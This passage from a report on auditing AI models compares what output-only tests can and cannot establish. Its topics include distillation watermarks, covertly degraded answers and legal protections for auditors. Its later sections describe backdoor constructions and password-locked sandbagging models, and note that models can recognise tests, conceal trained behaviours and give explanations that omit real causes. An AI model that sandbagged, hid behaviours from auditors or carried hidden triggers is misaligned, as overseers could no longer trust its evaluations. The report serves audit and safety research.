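A provider can try to prove copying afterwards by putting a statistical mark in its model's answers and later looking for it in a suspected copy. In one version, the software uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, then adds 2 to the selected tokens' logits. If those tokens would normally have a combined probability of 25%, this raises it to 71%. A student model trained on enough of this text may learn to favour the same tokens.

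Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of mark and found that students did not inherit them reliably. One method detected no sign of its mark in two of the three students. Another falsely flagged a student trained on unmarked answers, with a p-value of about 0.00000003, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence that the student had learned from marked answers. A provider that relied on this test could confidently accuse an innocent developer or university team.

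Watermarks can also distort a bias audit. If a reply repeats the applicant's name just before giving the grade, the name helps determine which tokens the watermark key favours. In the earlier résumé example, favouring only the token "8" would raise its probability from 33% to 79%. An auditor could mistake this for a bias towards that name, and repeating the prompt would not reveal the mistake. Testing many names for each group would reveal it, because the key favours different tokens for different names.

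A provider can also ask a suspected copy a set of test questions and count how often it gives the original's answers. Liu and colleagues tried this on three copies and four models that had not been trained on the original's answers. They compared each copy with each of the other models, and the copy scored higher in only 2 of 12 comparisons, while guessing would give about 6. The highest score went to a smaller model from Alibaba, which also developed the original. This method therefore doesn't give a provider sound grounds to accuse anyone of copying.

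Hiding or summarising the reasoning trace harms ordinary users less than deleting worked steps from the reply, because the model still reasons before it answers. It deprives copiers of especially useful training text, although Anthropic says some obtained it anyway. Auditors lose possible evidence of why the model chose an answer. That loss may be small for bias audits, since Karvonen and Marks found that a model's written reasoning can leave out the race or sex that changed its decision.

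### Secretly altered answers

In their September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation, US security agencies recommended that providers consider giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the advice applies when a provider is highly confident that a request is malicious, and that the provider would not tell the user the answer had been altered. The Next Web reports that the agencies also suggest informing legitimate researchers.

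The argument for secretly giving suspected copiers worse answers is that they can work around an open refusal. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe copiers whose software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. A slightly worse answer may not trigger that switch. The copier also pays for the bad answers and may not discover the problem until after training a model on them.

However, the same advisory says that copiers have sophisticated systems for detecting such countermeasures, so a well-funded company may notice altered answers sooner than an academic with a small budget. Jiang's results and the October benchmark also suggest that most alterations do little to weaken a student. Neither study tested the agencies' exact proposal, but the harm to a wrongly flagged auditor is easy to foresee, and the benefit to providers is uncertain.

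Suppose a model favours white names by 4 percentage points, and an auditor sends it 1,000 pairs of résumés in random order. Halfway through, the provider flags the account and starts returning decisions that ignore the applicant's name. The auditor would measure a gap of about 2 points and would publish a false result without knowing it. The Next Web raises the same concern about ordinary customers, who would get worse answers with no way to find out.

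Large audits could easily attract suspicion. According to CyberInsider, the agencies tell providers to watch for automated activity around the clock, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and coordinated activity across different routes. A research team that opened a new account and ran an audit overnight could match the first two signs, and a pooled audit could match the third.

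Informing legitimate researchers would help only those the provider already recognises. An auditor can register, but the provider then knows which queries belong to the audit and could answer those queries more fairly than usual. An unregistered auditor avoids that risk but may receive altered answers. Comparing results from both kinds of account would help reveal either problem.

Openly refusing a misclassified auditor or asking for identification would do much less harm than secretly altering the answers, because the auditor would at least know that data were missing. Secret alteration is hard to justify unless the provider has evidence beyond traffic patterns, such as stolen payment cards or links to a known campaign. In the earlier example, a provider that acted on the detector alone would give altered answers to more than ten innocent accounts for every copier.

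### What outside researchers are allowed to do

Providers' terms of service are the first constraint on an auditor. Terms that forbid using outputs to develop competing models don't normally prevent someone from measuring a gap in how a model treats two groups. They could cover training a surrogate model, depending on how the provider defines competition. A provider can also close an account without going to court. Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen more than once while Southen was investigating whether its image generator reproduced images from films.

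*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for good-faith research. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow rules for testing and disclosure. Under a technical one, companies would not suspend those researchers' accounts, or would at least give them a fair appeal. The paper suggested that universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that companies could not choose only friendly researchers. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

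The companies' response was limited. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, but the authors found its scope unclear. A promise not to sue doesn't stop an automated system from closing an account or altering the answers the account receives. The 2024 proposal did not address altered answers, which a safe harbour written today would need to cover.

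US hacking law is less of a threat to auditors than it once seemed. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms prohibited. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In March 2020 a federal court in Washington concluded that breaking a website's terms would not by itself violate the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced a real threat of prosecution. Other courts don't have to follow that decision, but the Supreme Court's narrow reading of the Act in *Van Buren* the next year supports it. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but its definition of that research focuses on security flaws and may not cover a study of bias.

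These decisions don't remove the risk of a contract claim. In 2022 a court found that hiQ Labs, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting profiles, even though an appeals court had doubted that collecting public profiles violated hacking law. An auditor who returns under a false name after a ban takes a greater legal risk than one who only breaks the terms, for the same reason a copier would.

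Copyright law offers auditors little help. US law bans bypassing digital locks, and in 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into bias and other flaws in generative AI. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

The European Union gives regulators stronger rights than it gives independent researchers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A university team can't require this access on its own. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers over these models.

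The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a safe harbour. Companies that signed its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them for testing and publishing within certain rules. But the commitment concerns systemic risks, so an auditor studying bias in hiring can't count on its protection. The four risks that every signatory must assess are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

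The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data held by very large online platforms and search engines. This access covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service as one of these. The Act doesn't give researchers a general right to send a model as many prompts as an audit needs.

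## What outputs alone can establish

Few laws or company policies give independent researchers more than a model's outputs to study. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outputs are not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a model may behave differently under untested conditions. Models with different internals can give the same outputs, and outputs do not show why a model behaves as it does. Casper and colleagues conclude that close scrutiny requires white-box access and information about how the developer built the model.

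Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, accept that black-box access has blind spots but call it the minimum for any meaningful audit. Outputs come from the system that people use. Training data and code are less conclusive, because the same data and code can produce models that behave very differently. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and having the weights to also being able to inspect every part.

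How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to establish.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model did this | A full record of the prompt and reply, and evidence of which system wrote the reply |
| It does this at a given rate in a given use | Many queries, drawn at random from that use, with a margin of error |
| It never does this | An argument that covers every possible input |
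| It does this because of that | An experiment that changes the suspected cause and leaves everything else alone |

One transcript is enough to show that a model rejected an applicant and wrote that she might become pregnant. The auditor doesn't need statistics or access to the model's weights.

Researchers can estimate how often a model does something from a sample of prompts, even if the sample covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one, and the same holds for prompts. But the sample must resemble real use, and an outsider often does not know what real users send.

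It is much harder to establish from outputs alone that a model never does something. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 randomly chosen real requests and sees no failures. The auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, but that still allows about 300 failures per million requests. Godinot and colleagues point out that an auditor would have to test every input to prove the absence of misconduct by observation. Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can give a guarantee without further assumptions about the system.

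White-box access does not yet provide that guarantee for large models either. A full understanding of a model's calculations could rule out some failures, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to scale such analysis beyond simple tasks.

### Conditions that nobody tried

Random sampling also tends to miss behaviours that depend on a rare condition. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to give only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and to behave normally with everyone else. An auditor who never claims to work there will not see this behaviour.

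Someone might guess that condition, but others are practically impossible to guess. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the decision when the input contains a secret trigger. It could then charge applicants for advice on changing a few insignificant digits in their applications to guarantee approval.

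The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the added mechanism overrides the decision. Otherwise, the original model decides.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can add such a backdoor whatever the original training method. An auditor with realistic computing power who can only send queries cannot distinguish the altered model from the original. Seeing examples of triggered inputs does not help the auditor make a new one. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Cryptographers generally believe they do, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

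The theorem concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and a trainer who plants a backdoor on purpose. It shows that queries cannot establish that no hidden trigger exists. It is not evidence that any commercial language model contains a backdoor. It also does not undermine claims about rates, because ordinary applications would almost never contain a valid signature.

An auditor with the weights might notice the mechanism that checks signatures, which this construction does not hide. But a second theorem shows that even the weights may not be enough to detect a backdoor. It applies to a simple type of model with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights the trainer normally draws at random. A malicious trainer can instead draw weights that look random but contain a secret pattern. If certain mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard, no efficient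 method can detect this backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. Its weakness, which the signature version does not share, is that the trigger is the same small change to every input, so anyone who learns it from one example can use it on others.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a more encouraging result about data poisoning, a common attack in which the attacker plants the backdoor only through the labels on training examples. The model has to learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn it too. Poisoning therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn. The result does not cover the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, which bypass the labels. It also assumes that the defender has examples of triggered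 inputs, and getting those may be the hardest part.

### When a model can recognise a test

An audit does not test how a model behaves when it is not being audited. When asked later, the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested usually recognised rankings of otherwise identical applications as fairness tests. This does not show that they had changed their rankings for that reason, since equal applications should be ranked equally anyway.

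The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* gives evidence of how hard it would be to catch a model that behaved differently in tests. Sandbagging means underperforming in an evaluation. One team at the institute trained five models, some to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and others as decoys. A second team tried ten methods of finding the underperformers.

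Black-box methods had very little success. The second team read transcripts and wrote prompts designed to make the models admit to sandbagging, but the first team had trained its models to imitate weaker ones very closely. Detectors based on the models' internal activity worked somewhat better, until the first team added odd behaviours that caused false alarms. Fine-tuning on one correct example from the test restored full performance every time, but it also improved the decoys, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging.

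People had trained these models to hide their abilities. The institute notes that a model might be easier to catch if it decided for itself when to underperform, because it would have to reason about that decision. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outputs can fail to reveal such behaviour, but weak evidence about how often it occurs.

A bias auditor can reduce the risk by making prompts look like real use, for example by comparing applications that also differ in quality. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested rarely identified such comparisons as fairness tests.

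### Searching for biases that nobody listed

An audit that tests only for bias linked to names will miss bias linked to writing style. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for biases that an auditor has not thought of. They count any systematic effect of an attribute on a model's decisions as a bias, whether or not it is unfair.

Their software sorts a set of inputs, such as loan applications, into ten groups by meaning. A language model reads three inputs from each group and, without seeing the audited model's answers, proposes attributes that might affect the decision. It also writes instructions for adding each attribute to an application or removing it. A second check discards attributes whose edits would also change something else, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.

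The audited model then produces a decision and an explanation for both versions of each application. The researchers begin with 20 applications per group and double the number at each stage. They apply McNemar's test to the pairs whose decisions flip, and correct for the number of attributes. They stop early if the evidence is already strong or if there is almost no chance of a significant result. They also drop any attribute that appears as a reason in more than 30% of the model's ordinary answers or of the flipped pairs. The remaining attributes affect decisions but rarely appear among the stated reasons.

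The researchers tested seven models: Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. They used 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

| Task | Attribute that raised acceptance | Models affected | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Name or other cue associated with Black applicants | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
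| Hiring | Ability in Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Proficiency in English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Female | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority race, or a name suggesting it | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

The effects of sex and race are in the same direction as most of those Gao and colleagues found in recent models. The effects of language and formality are more interesting because an audit limited to demographic groups would have missed them. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who knew Spanish even though the job description did not mention languages.

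The list contains fewer independent findings than it seems to, because the software often proposed several versions of one attribute, including six for gender in the hiring task. Only 67% of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, which is surprising for results that passed a stricter test. All the hiring decisions concerned software engineers, so the preference for women might not extend to other jobs.

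Arcuschin and colleagues also checked the method by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B through its system prompt. The method found 85% of the secret biases, always with the right direction, and correctly excluded all the biases that Gemma stated openly. Such a search shortens the list of untested biases, but it can find only those that its language model proposes.

### Reasons that leave something out

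In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 made different decisions on two loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model explained its decisions by describing the same debts as a decisive problem in one reply and as outweighed by good credit in the other, and it mentioned religion in neither.

Across 2,500 pairs, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision flipped. That figure may exaggerate how often the model left out a real influence, because the model answered each version only once and some decisions flip at random. The reported p-value implies that roughly 350 pairs flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Only the difference, about 90 pairs, is evidence that religion mattered. The model cited religion in about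 43 of the flipped pairs. If all of those were among the 90, it would have cited religion in nearly half the cases where religion made a difference.

Even on that generous reading, the written reasons omitted religion about half the time. An auditor should therefore not treat an explanation that omits a demographic attribute as evidence of a fair decision, or assume that one mentioning race proves race had an effect. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. Of the 30 attributes that the study flagged in other models, it excluded 10 for Grok because Grok mentioned them and 17 because their effect on Grok was not significant.

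### Different internals, same conduct

Two models can give the same answers through different calculations. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network can be converted into another of similar size that gives the same output for every input, but whose weights do not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. Further training would therefore fail to remove a bias from the converted network, and no test of its outputs could reveal this beforehand.

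Casper and colleagues also warn that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

The best reply is that discrimination is a matter of conduct. If two hiring models make the same decision about every possible application, each applicant fares the same under both, even if the models work differently inside. An applicant rejected because of race has been discriminated against even if nobody can find race in the model's weights. If a model represents race internally but this never affects its decisions, nobody has been treated differently because of it. New York's Local Law 144 takes this approach by requiring bias audits that measure results and need not examine the model's internals.

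This reply works only if the outputs match on all the inputs that matter. Casper and colleagues are right that two models can produce the same outputs on an auditor's test and differ elsewhere. Studying the internals may then help predict what the test missed. It may also help with repairs, because a developer who knows which part of a model causes a problem can change that part instead of training on more examples and hoping the fix generalises.

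As with political slant, outputs cannot establish what a developer intended. Intent matters because, as Cen and Alur note, much of US law considers it when deciding whether someone is to blame. Evidence of intent would have to come from documents, training records or testimony.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box explanations often fail to identify what caused a decision, and that models' own accounts of their reasoning are unreliable. The evidence from Claude Sonnet 4 supports the second point. But an auditor can change the suspected cause and see whether the decision changes, without asking the model for a reason.

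*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated such experiments. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that generated random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The names of two variables had misled the model. When the software renamed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. A complete investigation of 5 to 15 experiments cost $1 to $2.

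The researchers then gave an AI agent a transcript and asked it to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the three tools that read the model's internal activity improved the agent's predictions. Their outputs often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them as cause and effect. The test excluded tools that change internal activity, because an agent with such tools could run the experiment directly instead of predicting its result.

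Paired-prompt audits are experiments of the same kind. Outputs are enough to establish a cause in the prompt, such as the applicant's name. They are weaker evidence of a cause inside the model, such as an inference about race from the name. Karvonen and Marks investigated that kind of cause more directly with internal edits. Outputs are even weaker evidence of why training produced the bias. A developer could investigate that by training two models that differ only in the suspected data and comparing them.

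### What looking inside has added

Researchers have tried to measure the value of internal access by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking investigators to find it. In a well-known auditing game from 2025, four teams of people with different levels of access looked for an objective that the organisers had trained the model to conceal. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams succeeded. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck, and a team cannot repeat the game once it knows the answer.

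*AuditBench* replaces the teams with an AI agent that can repeat the search. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit them. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses.

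The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also worked through text. One had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other supplied the first words of the model's reply. Results from tools that used internal activity depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on models with stronger training against confession.

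The three best tools all count as black-box because they do not inspect the weights, but they need more control over the text than a normal chat service gives outside auditors. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, investigated when internal access does help. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some explained the rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measured how strongly each part of the input affected the decision improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other internal tools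 did not reliably help.

All these comparisons use behaviours that researchers planted, and the method of planting can affect the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models to follow the same hidden rules with less damage to their general abilities. One internal tool that had given no reliable benefit tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Wang and colleagues also trained medical models with hidden biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Again, how well the bias could be uncovered varied with how well the training had preserved the rest of the model. Poor results for internal tools may therefore be partly due to damage to the test models.

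Casper and colleagues' conclusion still holds for claims that a model is free of some behaviour, and for detecting deliberate concealment. The experiments do not support a general assumption that access to the weights lets an auditor find more. Gains from internal tools have so far been modest and uneven, and better prompting has often achieved as much.

### What a successful copy shows

If a student model learns to solve mathematics problems from another model's answers, those answers must have contained enough information to teach much of the skill. Outputs can therefore reveal more than superficial behaviour. However, the student may still solve the problems in a different way, or behave differently on problems the copier never sent to the original model.

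In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested what a copy of a model can capture and what it can miss. They trained models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients, planted a flaw in 24 of them, and left eight unaltered. GPT-6 Astra could query each model but not see its weights. It wrote a surrogate as a sum of simple terms, typically 128.

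On average, these surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the original models' scores. The originals included neural networks and collections of decision trees, so a close copy can work quite differently inside. For two of the neural networks, giving GPT-6 Astra the weights as well raised this figure only from 94.7% to 95.1%.

GPT-6 Astra also found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, though a simple program written for the task found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra reported many other problems, and 60% of those the researchers could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described real features of the models that were too small to count, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

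A surrogate can score well on average and still leave something out. A simpler surrogate with only 42 terms reproduced 95.9% of the variation on average, and at least 90.4% for every model, but it had almost no terms for combinations of characteristics. Some of the planted flaws made a model underestimate the risk for patients with a particular combination of two or three characteristics, who made up 6% to 13% of patients. The simpler surrogate could represent such a flaw only roughly, if at all.

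Copying is even more likely to miss rare behaviour. A copy could agree with the original on 99.9% of prompts and lack every behaviour that appears on fewer than one prompt in a thousand. If the original contained the signature backdoor, a copier without the key would almost certainly never trigger it, even with millions of prompts, so the copy would learn only the original's ordinary answers.

A faithful copy also reproduces the original's mistakes. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships it found in the unaltered stroke models, such as combinations of symptoms that seemed to change a patient's risk. The surrogates described the models accurately, but much of what the models had learned was noise. Only 11% of the relationships held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of characteristics.
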